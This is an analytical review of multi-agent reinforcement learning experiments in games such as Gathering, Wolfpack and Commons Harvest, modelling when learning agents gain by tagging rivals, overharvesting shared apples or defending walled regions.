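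Two aggressive agents gather nothing while they duel. Each five-step round produces at least one successful attack with probability 3/4, so a duel lasts 6.7 steps on average. The winner then has 25 steps alone. If both succeed in the same round, let a coin toss decide which of them goes out, so that each wins half the duels. The returns per 1,000 steps, in the notation of the payoff matrix, are:

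| $s$ | $T$ | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 286 | 200 | 158 | 114 | Greed and fear, but $2R=T+S$ |
| 1.2 | 714 | 600 | 395 | 286 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.9 | 714 | 950 | 395 | 286 | Stag Hunt |

At $s=1.9$, apples are plentiful and agents have no greed motive to attack a peaceful partner, since an attacker earns 714 while two peaceful agents earn 950 each. They still have a fear motive, because an agent facing an aggressor gets 395 by fighting and 286 by continuing to pick apples. At $s=0.4$ both motives are present, but the game narrowly fails the definition of a social dilemma. One agent can pick everything that two would have picked, so a one-sided attack moves apples from victim to attacker without wasting any.

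The rule for simultaneous hits can change which game the agents are playing. If a double hit sends both agents out, each aggressor at $s=1.2$ earns 263 instead of 395. That is less than a peaceful victim earns, so the prisoner's dilemma turns into Chicken. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) reports a similar problem in a version of Gathering where nearby apples speed up regrowth. Agents that could time each other out in the same step kept doing so, and neither could earn anything. The experimenters treated the rule as an error and removed it.

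### Bystanders take most of the benefit

With more than two agents, the attacker has to share what the victim leaves behind. Let there be $n$ equal agents, with apples scarce enough that $n-1$ of them can pick the whole supply. Each gets $s/n$ per step in peace and $s/(n-1)$ when one is out. The difference is $s/[n(n-1)]$, aiming costs $s/n$ per step, and the condition for a profitable attack becomes

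$$\frac{qN}{n-1}>c.$$

With the same numbers, the left side is 12.5 for two agents, 6.25 for three and about 4.2 for four. The attacker loses 5 by attacking, so an attack is worthwhile in a group of three but not in a group of four. In a group of twelve, the time-out would have to last more than 110 steps, instead of 25, for an attack to be worthwhile.

Economists who study contests reached the same conclusion earlier. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, compares lobbyists' efforts to improve their own case with efforts to damage a particular rival's, and calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it occurs mainly when there are few contestants. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) explain why in their survey, *Sabotage in Contests*. Extra effort improves a contestant's chances against everyone, while sabotage improves them only against the rival it hits and also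 helps all the other contestants, who did nothing to bring this about. The contestants' chances of winning always sum to one, so whatever one loses goes to the rest, as in an orchard with too few apples.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Chowdhury and Gürtler know of few tests of group size. The one they discuss is an experiment that Harbring and Irlenbusch published in 2008, which found that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage. But sabotage in that experiment damaged all opponents at once, so no unharmed bystanders shared the benefit. The result is therefore weak evidence about a beam that removes one agent at a time.

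*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) models animals that harm others at random in a well-mixed population of fixed size. Natural selection favours the harm when the victim's loss, divided by the number of other animals, exceeds what the attacker loses by acting. The orchard model gives exactly this condition. The victim's expected loss is $qNs/n$ apples, the attacker collects a fraction $1/(n-1)$ of it, and the attacker loses $cs/n$ by attacking. Patel and colleagues conclude that such harm is selfish. Earlier theorists had called it spite because they left out the part of the benefit that goes to the attacker.

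In all these formulas, $n$ should count only the agents that compete for what the victim leaves behind. If twelve agents are split into pairs across six patches and can't collect apples from other patches, the ten agents elsewhere gain nothing from a removal, and the condition is again $qN>c$, as in the two-agent game. Dilution weakens as agents become less able to move between patches.

Biology offers some support for this. Patel and colleagues give the example of male fig wasps that compete for females inside a single fig. Rivals evolved to interfere with one another more strongly as competition became more local in the simulations of *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*. When offspring stay close to home, an animal gets a larger direct benefit from harming its neighbours, but those neighbours are more likely to be kin. The two effects cancel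 exactly in the territory model that Patel and colleagues analyse. Agents that learn from the apples they collect themselves have no kin, so only the first effect applies to them.

Removing a rival can also change the supply. In the twelve-player orchard of Perolat and colleagues, an agent in time-out leaves apples unpicked, and those apples help other apples regrow. Neither the model nor Gathering includes this effect.

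### Scarcity and time-outs in Gathering

In the main experiment on the two-agent case, Leibo and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, in many versions of Gathering that differed in how long an apple took to reappear ($N_{\text{apple}}$) and how long a tagged agent stayed out ($N_{\text{tagged}}$). They measured how often trained agents fired the beam while both were in play. Including the time when one agent was out would have automatically lowered the rate in versions with long time-outs, because an agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is out.

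Agents fired more when apples grew back more slowly and when time-outs were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where further training changed an agent's rate of fire, it nearly always raised it. Both effects are in the same direction as in the model, where a smaller supply (down to $s=h$) and a longer removal each improve the return on an attack.

The paper's names for the two settings are easy to misread. It calls $N_{\text{apple}}$ "abundance", although a higher value means fewer apples. It calls $N_{\text{tagged}}$, the length of the time-out, "conflict-cost", but a longer time-out harms the agent that gets hit and benefits the attacker. The finding that agents were highly aggressive when conflict-cost was high therefore means that they were highly aggressive when a hit removed a rival for longer.

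When both agents shoot, a longer time-out raises both greed and fear. In the model at $s=1.2$, doubling the time-out from 25 steps to 50 raises greed from 114 apples to 233 and fear from 109 to 274. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether agents would hold back if they had to give up more to attack. Testing that would require changing $c$, for example by adding a penalty for each shot or a wait between shots.

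Firing rates have another weakness as evidence that firing is profitable. When apples grow back slowly, agents sometimes have nothing to pick and can fire without giving up any apples. Some of the extra firing under scarcity may therefore come from idle agents. This could also help explain why the firing rate changed gradually, although the model predicts a sharp threshold.

The payoff matrices are better evidence because they record how many apples each agent collected. Leibo and colleagues took the peaceful and aggressive policies from the two extremes and played them against each other at every combination of the two settings. Some combinations produced no social dilemma. Most of the others produced a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent collected more apples by being aggressive, whether its rival was peaceful or aggressive.

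An attacker gets the orchard to itself for a while, which explains the greed. Two aggressive agents typically take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressor never gets that time, which explains the fear. The duels in the model produce the same ordering at $s=1.2$.

The model does less well on Stag Hunt. It predicts that greed disappears before fear as apples become more plentiful, so Stag Hunts should be common when apples are abundant. The experiment found mostly prisoner's dilemmas. One possible reason is that the model's aggressor never stops attacking, whereas a trained policy may pick nearby apples first and shoot when it has a clear line. It would then give up fewer apples by attacking than the model assumes.

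### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the game the same and varied how heavily agents discount later rewards, how much past experience they store, and how large their neural networks are. All three affected how often agents attacked.

More patient agents attacked more, because an attacker gives up reward while aiming and benefits only later. In the model, with the default discount factor of 0.99, 25 steps alone after five steps of aiming are worth as much as 21.1 immediate steps. Attempts succeed half the time, so the expected gain is 10.6, while the five steps spent aiming are worth 4.9 after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, these values fall to 2.7 and 4.1, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. When apples are scarce, attacking becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.93.

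In Gathering, patience can encourage attacks because the delayed reward comes from the attack itself. This differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience usually helps cooperation because a player who cares about later rounds has more to lose from retaliation.

When apples came back very quickly, even patient agents didn't learn to attack. According to the paper, an agent can't keep up with the supply even by itself, so it has no use for its rival's share. In the model this is the case $s\ge2h$, where the gain is zero at any discount factor.

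A larger store of experience had the opposite effect, making agents attack less. The experimenters compared stores of 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, which hold the last 100 and the last 1,000 episodes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of a rival helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming. In the model, dodging lowers $q$, and when apples are scarce, attacking is no longer worthwhile once $q$ falls below $c/N$, which is 0.2 in the example.

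That explanation is plausible, but the rate of fire can't confirm it because it includes misses. Alternatively, an agent with a longer memory might attack less because it is learning to aim from old records of how its rival moved. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that when several agents learn at once, old records describe co-players who have since changed.

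*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's own summary of the work, shows that agents with a larger network tagged their rivals more often than agents with a smaller one at every level of scarcity shown. The standard network in these experiments was tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

The team's explanation is that attacking is the harder skill. An agent can pick apples well while almost ignoring its rival, and each apple brings an immediate reward. To benefit from removing its rival, the agent has to track a moving target, line up the beam and hit twice, all without reward, and then pick the apples the rival would have taken. A larger network has more capacity to represent that chain of steps.

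In the model, beginners may face a further obstacle. Suppose an agent in the scarce orchard with $s=0.4$ succeeds in only one attempt in ten. It gains 0.5 apples on average from each attempt and loses 1, so shooting leaves it worse off. The agent may learn this and stop practising, although a more accurate agent would gain from shooting in the same orchard. Its occasional random actions give it only a little more practice.

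### Wolfpack, where cooperation is the harder skill

Wolfpack, the second game in the 2017 paper, helps test whether larger networks make agents less cooperative in general. Two agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each gets more if both are there. The rationale is that scavengers may steal the carcass from a lone wolf. Neither wolf can attack the other. The defecting policy is to catch the prey alone, which leaves the other wolf with nothing from that capture.

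The experimenters varied the bonus for hunting together and the distance within which a wolf counts as present. They measured cooperation by the average number of wolves at each capture. A larger bonus or a larger distance led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then going after the prey together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. The payoff matrices included prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

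In Wolfpack, larger networks cooperated more. A wolf can hunt alone without tracking its partner, but a joint hunt requires it to track both partner and prey. Larger networks thus helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was shooting in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. In both games, patience made agents less cooperative, and a larger store of experience made them more cooperative.

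Two games can therefore have the same type of payoff matrix while their agents respond in opposite ways to a larger network. The matrix shows the rewards that trained policies get, but not how hard those policies were to learn. Agents start knocking out rivals only if doing it well increases their reward and they can learn to do it that well.

The paper says that the learners model only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", without deliberation. DeepMind's summary describes them less carefully, as an approximation of the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The network-size result supports the paper's description, since a perfectly rational agent would not need a bigger network to notice that attacking raises its reward. The result is little help in predicting what far larger models would do. Extra capacity should matter less, and the payoffs more, once agents can master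 both skills, but an experiment with two small networks can't establish that.

### Later tests

Wang and colleagues returned to Gathering in 2018 with a different learning method. They trained actor-critic agents, which learn a policy directly alongside an estimate of how well it will do. Apples reappeared after 40 frames, and two hits removed an agent for 20. The team produced aggressive policies by training agents on their own reward alone, and cooperative ones by also giving them half of the other agent's reward. It then blended the two in varying proportions, taking each action with probability

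$$\pi^{w}=w\,\pi^{C}+(1-w)\,\pi^{D},$$

so that $w$ runs from 0, fully aggressive, to 1, fully cooperative.

An agent got more reward as it became less cooperative while its rival's policy stayed fixed, and the pair got more reward as both became more cooperative. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but with intermediate degrees of cooperation. The result is useful because it came from a different algorithm and a different way of producing cooperative and uncooperative policies. But it covers only one pair of delays, so it confirms that aggression can increase an agent's reward in Gathering but doesn't test the effect of scarcity.

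The same paper adds a policy that deliberately responds to the rival's behaviour, which the 2017 agents lacked. A separate network uses the last 50 states to estimate how cooperative the rival is, mainly from how often it fires. The agent then plays a slightly more cooperative policy than the one it has detected. Two such agents that began by shooting at each other ended up gathering peacefully. Attacking this kind of opponent takes time to aim and also makes the opponent more aggressive. However, Wang and colleagues built this response in, and selfish learners might not develop it by themselves.

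Two papers from 2026 touch on scarcity but don't settle when knocking out a rival pays. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies AI agents that decide at each step whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater diversity of models both made dangerous overloads more likely, while group formation among the agents made overloads less likely. The harm comes from crowding, and no agent removes another. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write code for ten-agent Gathering, but all ten agents ran the same program, so none could gain by attacking where the others did not.

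The other requirement is that agents can acquire the skill. Yasir and colleagues used a grid Stag Hunt that resembles Wolfpack in that two agents must reach a moving animal together. They built eight variants by making the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement each either predictable or random. A predictable stag walks towards the nearest agent. They trained five pairs of agents in each variant, for 4 million steps per pair.

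In five variants, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, they almost always settled for plants. Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the safer but less rewarding equilibrium.

The agents failed in a variant where only the stag's movement was random. They did better when its starting square was random as well, although that variant is more complex by the paper's count. The stag's movement seems to matter more than the number of random elements.

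The risk that a partner will forage instead of hunting is a weak explanation for the failures. In the variant where only movement was random, the measured payoffs make hunting the better choice if the partner hunts more than about one time in ten. Agents that learned to hunt in training without the plant reward also kept hunting when that reward returned, which counts against this explanation. In the two harder variants, two trained hunters averaged about 10.8 and 8.4 points each, compared with less than 2 for two foragers.

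In a control experiment in the appendix, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. This policy had no partner to distrust and no reason to defect, yet it did badly in the same three variants. The agents most likely lacked a way to discover the joint hunt. Training may fail to discover a skilled attack for the same reason, so peaceful behaviour after training is weak evidence that attacking wouldn't raise an agent's reward.

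## What changes when harvesting destroys the shared resource?

In Gathering, apples grow back at the same rate no matter how many the agents eat. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so eating one apple can leave the group with several fewer later. Agents can therefore harm one another just by harvesting, and knocking out a co-player can leave more apples for everyone else.

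### What one apple costs

At each step, the chance that an apple appears in an empty cell is 0.1 if more than four apples are within two squares, 0.05 if there are three or four, 0.01 if there are one or two, and zero if there are none.

Eating an apple slows regrowth in a nearby empty cell only if it reduces the number of apples around that cell from five to four, from three to two, or from one to none. In a thick patch, where every empty cell has at least six apples around it, an agent can eat one without slowing regrowth.

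Suppose an apple lies near four empty cells, each with exactly five apples around it. When an agent eats the apple, the chance of regrowth in each empty cell falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The eaten apple's own cell still has more than four neighbouring apples, so it refills after ten steps on average, and the patch is then as it was before. If agents pick new apples as soon as they appear, the four cells would have produced $4\times0.1\times10=4$ apples in those ten steps had the agent left the apple alone. They produce two instead, so the group loses two apples because the agent ate one.

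A lone agent bears the whole loss and ends up one apple worse off. Among twelve agents who share new apples equally, each loses $2/12\approx0.17$. The agent that ate the apple is still 0.83 ahead, while the other eleven have lost 1.83 between them. In general, if eating an apple costs the group $m$ future apples and $n$ agents share them, eating pays when

$$\frac{m}{n}<1.$$

Perolat and colleagues give the same condition in economic terms: agents keep harvesting while their marginal gain exceeds their share of the marginal social cost.

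The two-apple loss is a rough estimate. If nobody picks the new apples during the ten steps, each cell can refill only once, and the expected loss is about one. But the calculation also ignores the fact that each apple that fails to appear slows regrowth around it. It leaves out discounting and assumes that all twelve agents are equally likely to get the new apples. If only three agents use the patch, each loses 0.67 of an apple instead of 0.17.

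The last apple in a patch is a different case. Say the patch could recover and supply 0.2 apples per step for the remaining 500 steps. Eating its last apple then costs the group 100 apples, and one agent's share of that is about eight. Even one agent among twelve should leave the apple alone, provided that the others do too. If a co-player is about to take it, the agent saves nothing by holding back. With a probability $\rho$ that somebody else takes the apple anyway, eating it pays when

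$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{m}{n}<1,$$

which here means that $\rho$ must exceed 0.88. So an agent may overharvest a thick patch out of greed, because others bear most of the loss, and finish off a thin one out of fear that somebody else will.

### Twelve agents in an open orchard

Perolat and colleagues first trained an agent alone, on a small map where even a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple. It learned to harvest almost optimally without destroying the orchard. An independent reinforcement learner can therefore learn to limit its harvest when it bears the full loss from overharvesting.

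The main experiment put twelve agents on a larger map without inner walls. The map was designed so that one agent could not deplete the shared resource alone, but several together easily could. Every agent had the time-out beam.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents did little damage. They began by wandering at random and eating whatever they came across, and the orchard stayed full throughout each episode. The group's total harvest was close to its peak. The agents found no benefit in tagging and soon learned not to do it.

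As the agents improved, they headed for the densest patches and ate faster. From around episode 900, they ate apples faster than the orchard could regrow them, and halfway through a typical episode it was bare. Each agent had become better at picking apples, but the depletion left all of them with fewer. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

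The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, they could tag a co-player and eat what it would have eaten. They then began tagging one another when apples were less scarce, and later when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, and by the end the orchard lasted the whole episode.

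### Why shooting raised the harvest

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to population size. Agents in time-out don't eat, so fewer agents harvest at any moment and the apples have time to grow back. Keeping an average of four of the twelve agents in time-out takes 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode, or about 13 per agent. Agents also don't eat while they are aiming.

When eating an apple now prevents more than one from growing later, the group gains from every apple that a player in time-out doesn't eat. A hit can therefore increase the total number of apples collected in the commons game, whereas in Gathering it can only pass apples from one player to another.

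It also changes the attacker's calculation. In the earlier model of a group with a fixed supply, an attempt that cost $c$ steps and had a probability $q$ of removing the target for $N$ steps paid when $qN/(n-1)>c$. Here each apple the target doesn't eat is worth $m$ future apples, of which the attacker gets a share of $1/n$, so the condition is roughly

$$\frac{qNm}{n}>c.$$

With the earlier numbers ($q=0.5$, $N=25$, $c=5$) and twelve agents, $m$ has to exceed 4.8 for an attack to be worthwhile. That rules out an attack in the patch from the worked example, where $m$ is 2, but not one that protects one of the last apples. This fits the experiment, where tagging began under extreme scarcity and spread later. Better aim may explain part of that spread, because for an agent that always hits, $m$ only has to exceed 2.4.

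As a control, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam. Sustainability, which measures when agents eat rather than how much, ended considerably lower, and agents often emptied the orchard before the episode was over. The beam therefore made a difference, but not necessarily by thinning the population, because armed agents may also keep their distance from one another or guard particular patches.

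Willis and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied the number of agents. They trained one agent in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, then added others one at a time up to seven. With two to four agents, the agents kept the orchard healthy in all five training runs. With five to seven, they ate all the apples early in the episode and nothing grew back. The larger groups had also had more training, so greater skill may account for some of the difference.

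A single agent in that orchard collected more apples than any group did in total, even after the researchers trained all seven agents on their combined reward. Willis and colleagues point out that the seven would have earned more if one had harvested alone while the other six stood in an empty corner. In principle a group should at least match a lone agent, but its members have to coordinate.

The link between the number of harvesters and collapse is easier to see in a model without a map. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulate a fishery with up to 64 learning agents. Each agent keeps its own catch, while all of them suffer from the smaller stock. Let $S$ be the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes, and $r$ its growth rate. If $n$ agents all fish at a maximum effort of 1, they catch a fraction $n/(2S)$ of the stock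 at each step, and a small remaining stock then multiplies by about $e^r$. It survives if $(1-n/2S)\,e^r>1$, or

$$S>\frac{n}{2(1-e^{-r})}.$$

At a growth rate of 1, two agents can fish at maximum effort without exhausting the stock if $S$ is above about 1.6, while 64 agents need $S$ above about 51. If $S$ were just below the threshold, the stock would be safe if a few agents didn't fish. Time-outs in the commons game similarly keep some agents from harvesting.

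Agents can also learn to hold back from fishing without others shooting at them. Danassis and colleagues let their agents observe a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, such as a date, that was unrelated to the fish. The agents could use this signal to learn to take turns harvesting or to leave the stock alone for a while. It raised the group's total earnings by 258% on average. The signal didn't change how agents were rewarded, so part of the original loss came from poor coordination rather than the incentive to overfish.

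### The collapse is easier to reproduce than the recovery

In later experiments, agents also depleted the shared resource. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), selfish agents in Harvest did well early in training, but as they became more efficient, they emptied the orchard progressively earlier in the episode. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), teams of language models also eventually exhausted a related orchard.

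The recovery is less dependable. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten agents in Harvest with a time-out beam, using a deep Q-network, the same kind of learning method as in 2017. Their average return peaked near 67 apples, then fell to about 50 and stayed there. Sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. These figures are averages over ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, whereas the original group began to recover after 1,500 episodes. The orchard could have supported larger harvests, since agents that also received a reward for a good reputation collected more than 110 apples each.

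In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) did see a recovery with a deep Q-network, in a single run. When they gave the same reward to agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method now more widely used, the agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with much longer training and different settings. Willis and colleagues, whose larger groups of agents collapsed, also used PPO.

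Caftory and colleagues suggest that memory explains the difference. PPO learns only from recent experience, so once every agent is greedy, it no longer has examples of a healthy orchard to learn from. A deep Q-network can still learn from older episodes it has stored. This may be part of the explanation, but Wu's agents also stored older episodes and still failed to recover. They could see only five squares in each direction, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original game, which may have made rivals harder to find and hit.

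PPO agents can learn restraint. Caftory and colleagues trained a separate network to predict rewards from comparisons of whole episodes, ranked by how much the group had collected. One version learned to give agents less reward for eating an apple with no other apples around it. Agents trained on the predicted rewards avoided the collapse. The other PPO agents therefore failed because of the reward they were trained on, perhaps together with the lack of older experience, and not because sparing an apple is too hard to learn.

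The 2017 recovery therefore shows what can happen when selfish agents have a beam, but it is not a general tendency of such groups.

### Taggers and non-taggers

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams at two points in training to find out whether tagging increased an agent's reward. The diagrams compared policies that use the beam with policies that don't.

After 500 episodes, every agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. Agents still learned not to tag during this period because most of the benefit of a time-out goes to bystanders, so an individual had little reason to tag.

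After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many agents tagged. Tagging was now the dominant choice, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. The average return across the group was highest with only five taggers, which means the agents had gone from too little tagging to too much.

Agents' effects on one another had also become more complicated. Once more than five agents had given up tagging, each additional agent that gave it up raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. Perolat and colleagues don't explain why. Presumably taggers gain because one fewer rival is tagging them, while non-taggers lose because one fewer agent is keeping down the number of harvesters.

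Calling agents cooperators because they never tag others would be misleading here, since they may be stripping a patch, and tagging may protect it.

### Is it still harm?

An agent that is hit loses the apples it would have eaten during the time-out. Whether it is worse off overall depends on whether we compare its total with what it would have eaten without that hit or with what it would have eaten in an orchard without beams. In a made-up example, suppose agents average 50 apples per episode in an orchard without beams and 80 in one where every agent shoots, and an agent misses about two apples during each time-out. Avoiding one hit would give an agent in the second orchard about two more apples, but even with the hits it averages 30 more than it would without beams.

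An agent deciding whether to fire faces the first comparison, since it controls a single shot and not the rules of the game. In that sense the shot harms its target, which loses something so that others can gain. Someone deciding whether the game should have a beam at all needs the second comparison, and by that standard the beam may help even the agents it hits.

Peaceful behaviour can also do more damage than an attack. An agent that collects 50 apples over 1,000 steps loses 1.25 apples when an attack puts it in a 25-step time-out. In the worked example, an agent that ate one apple left the other eleven with 1.83 fewer apples in total.

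The gains from tagging are also uneven. Non-taggers earn less than taggers. In the mix that gives the group its highest average, seven of the twelve agents don't tag, and each of them would earn more if it started. Perolat and colleagues found sharper divisions in their experiments with walls and with a single armed agent. We can't tell from an increase in the group's total whether the agents that spent the most time in time-out got any of it.

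### How much must agents share before they hold back?

If agents overharvest because others bear most of the loss, they should stop once they share enough of one another's rewards. Under the reward sharing of Willis and colleagues, in which each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward, eating an apple changes an agent's shared reward by

$$s\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)-(1-s)\frac{m}{n}=s-\frac{m}{n}.$$

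Restraint pays when $s$ is below $m/n$. For seven agents and a loss of two apples, the threshold is 0.29.

Willis and colleagues measured the threshold in Commons Harvest. The seven agents collected 295 apples in total at $s=0.33$ and 540 at $s=0.29$, and lower values brought no further improvement. Agents began to hold back when they kept less than a third of what they picked. The close match with the rough estimate is partly luck, because apples in this orchard grow back more slowly than in the 2017 game, but the size of the effect is plausible.

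Guo and colleagues' SocialJax suite has three Harvest maps for seven agents. They compared agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's total reward. Agents trained on their own rewards typically ate the last apple in a patch, which permanently stopped its regrowth. Agents trained on the group's total left more apples unpicked, and the group collected more.

In the open map, one self-interested agent among common-reward agents was enough to cut the others' returns severely. The common-reward agents tended to hold back when apples were scarce, which left the remaining apples to the self-interested agent.

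The two teams disagree about the incentives behind this. In the Schelling diagram of Guo and colleagues, an agent earns more reward by showing restraint if all its co-players do, and more by overharvesting only when some of them overharvest, so the dilemma involves fear but not greed. In the diagram of Willis and colleagues, an agent earns more by overharvesting however many co-players hold back. Both patterns are possible under the regrowth rule, since an agent can gain by thinning a dense patch and lose by emptying one that others would have spared. Which pattern a diagram shows depends on how the trained policies behave.

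The teams also differ on how much reward sharing a group needs to reach its best performance. Guo and colleagues varied how heavily each agent weighted a co-player's reward compared with its own. In the open map, agents needed to weight all rewards equally, which for seven agents means each keeps a 0.14 share of its own reward. Willis and colleagues found a threshold of 0.29, which corresponds to giving each co-player's reward only about 0.4 times the weight of one's own. One likely reason for the gap is that the agents in the Willis study first learned to harvest alone, where restraint increases an agent's own reward, before they met any rivals. Agents that have never seen a healthy orchard may need a stronger incentive to discover one. The teams also used different tests for when a group had reached its best performance.

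On the other two SocialJax maps, Commons Harvest: Closed and Commons Harvest: Partnership, less reward sharing was enough. The group reached 95% of its best return when each co-player's reward was weighted three quarters as much as the agent's own, or a share of about 0.18. These maps have rooms that agents can defend. When fewer agents use a patch, each bears more of the loss from depleting it, so each needs a smaller stake in the others' rewards to leave some apples so the patch can regrow.

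## Do walls, territory and unequal power make harm pay more?

In an open orchard, an agent that knocks out a rival shares the benefit with every other agent nearby. Walls can change that, because an agent that can keep everyone else out of a room full of apples collects whatever the room produces and doesn't share the gain from an attack with bystanders.

Economists call a resource with a single owner a private good. Perolat and colleagues start from the standard argument that the owner of such a good has a reason to leave some of the stock alone, because nobody else will harvest what grows from it. By the earlier rule, an agent gains by sparing an apple when $(1-\rho)m/n>1$. If a spared apple would lead to two future apples ($m=2$), this is never true for twelve agents, but it is true for an agent alone in a room ($n=1$) as long as $\rho$, the chance that somebody else takes the apple anyway,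 is below one half.

Whether $\rho$ stays that low depends on how well the agent defends its room. Suppose an intruder arrives at the only entrance every 50 steps and strips the room if it gets past the occupant. An occupant that stops each intruder with probability $q$ will stop $q/(1-q)$ of them on average before one gets through. At $q=0.5$ it stops one intruder and gains about 50 more steps of harvest. At $q=0.9$ it stops nine and gains about 450. If each encounter takes five steps of aiming, the occupant with $q=0.9$ spends about 50 steps to protect 450. Shooting at the entrance therefore increases future harvests, and it helps most where the occupant knows which way intruders will come.

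The same room is also worth attacking from outside, because an agent in a bare part of the map has no apples to pick and so gives up almost nothing by going after the occupant.

### One armed agent among twelve

Perolat and colleagues first looked for exclusion on their large open map. They gave only one of the twelve agents the time-out beam because they reasoned that an agent would need some advantage to keep the others out. Over several training runs, they recorded each agent's return and how widely it moved around the map.

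The armed agent stayed within a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner, where its greater power kept the others out as a wall would. The eleven unarmed agents stripped the rest of the map, while the armed agent generally kept its own patch healthy.

The armed agent's lead came partly from the other eleven agents' failure to harvest sustainably. Had they done so, its guarded corner would have been worth less compared with the open map. It's also unclear how much the guarding hurt the others. They lost access to the corner, but judging by what they did elsewhere, they would probably have stripped it too. An unarmed agent that got in would have gained a few apples at once, and the armed agent would have lost the rest of the episode's harvest.

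### Twelve armed agents on four maps

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the map. The basic version had four walled regions with one entrance each. Another added two entrances to every region, and a third removed the inner walls. These three maps differed only in their walls, with the apples in the same places. On the fourth map, each region again had a single entrance, but the apples in the top left region were closer together, so they regrew faster.

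Rewards were more unequal on the maps where a region had only one entrance. To find out whether the same agent stayed ahead, the team picked the one that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its rewards through the rest of training. Only the later episodes are informative, because the agent was chosen for its high rewards in the early ones.

| Map | Entrances per region | Early leader's advantage |
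|---|---|---|
| Equal regions | 1 | Large at first, then faded |
| One richer region | 1 | Lasted |
| Equal regions, porous walls | 3 | None |
| No inner walls | Open | None |

The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. On the map with equal regions, the others eventually caught up, presumably because an agent that learned to guard later could take a region just as good. The unequal map had only one rich region, and the agent that had learned to hold it kept its lead.

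With three entrances, an agent watching one leaves two open, so $q$ falls and the investment becomes less worthwhile. Every agent had the same weapon on all four maps, so lasting inequality arose without unequal power. It required a region that was better than the alternatives and that one agent could defend.

The equality score may be lower because the owners collected more from regions that a crowd would have stripped, even if the excluded agents collected no less than they would have on the open map.

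### Selfish agents do better behind walls

Melting Pot's Commons Harvest maps allow a similar comparison with other learning algorithms. In the first Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of sixteen agents on each map, either on their own rewards or on the group's average reward. The scores below are for V-MPO, the algorithm that did best across the suite. Each score is the average number of apples per player when agents play with their training partners.

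| Map | Random play | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30.0 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Closed (one player can defend a room) | 0.3 | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| Partnership (defence takes two players) | 0.2 | 21.1 | 45.3 |

On the open map, self-interested agents collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. The other two algorithms in the study, A3C and OPRE, scored 16.1 and 16.2, almost the same as V-MPO. One would expect such similar scores if the agents divided up the apples present at the start and very little grew back.

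On the closed map, V-MPO agents trained on their own rewards averaged 99 apples. Leibo and colleagues explain that agents inside a room can learn to shoot invaders in the corridor. Once they can defend the room, they have a reason to harvest sustainably, because they can expect to collect the future apples themselves. Agapiou and colleagues add that agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they have first learned to exclude others. This agrees with the inequality above, in which an agent gains by sparing apples only after $\rho$ has fallen.

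Agents trained on the group's reward showed the opposite pattern, scoring 66 on the open map and 26 on the closed one. A3C and OPRE showed the same reversal. In the open orchard, a shared reward gives agents a reason to hold back that they would otherwise lack. Self-interested agents behind a defended entrance already have that reason, so sharing adds little. It also makes learning harder, because with sixteen players an agent's reward rises by only $1/16\approx0.06$ for each apple eaten, no matter who eats it.

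A shared reward makes it hard to tell which actions earned it, and Leibo and colleagues also describe agents that become "lazy", collecting a share of what others produce without learning to contribute. Both problems are likely to be worse on the closed map, where an agent must find its way into a room before it can eat anything. Random players almost never get in, as their score of 0.3 indicates. A group-rewarded agent also gains less from shooting an intruder, because the apples the intruder eats count towards the agent's own reward.

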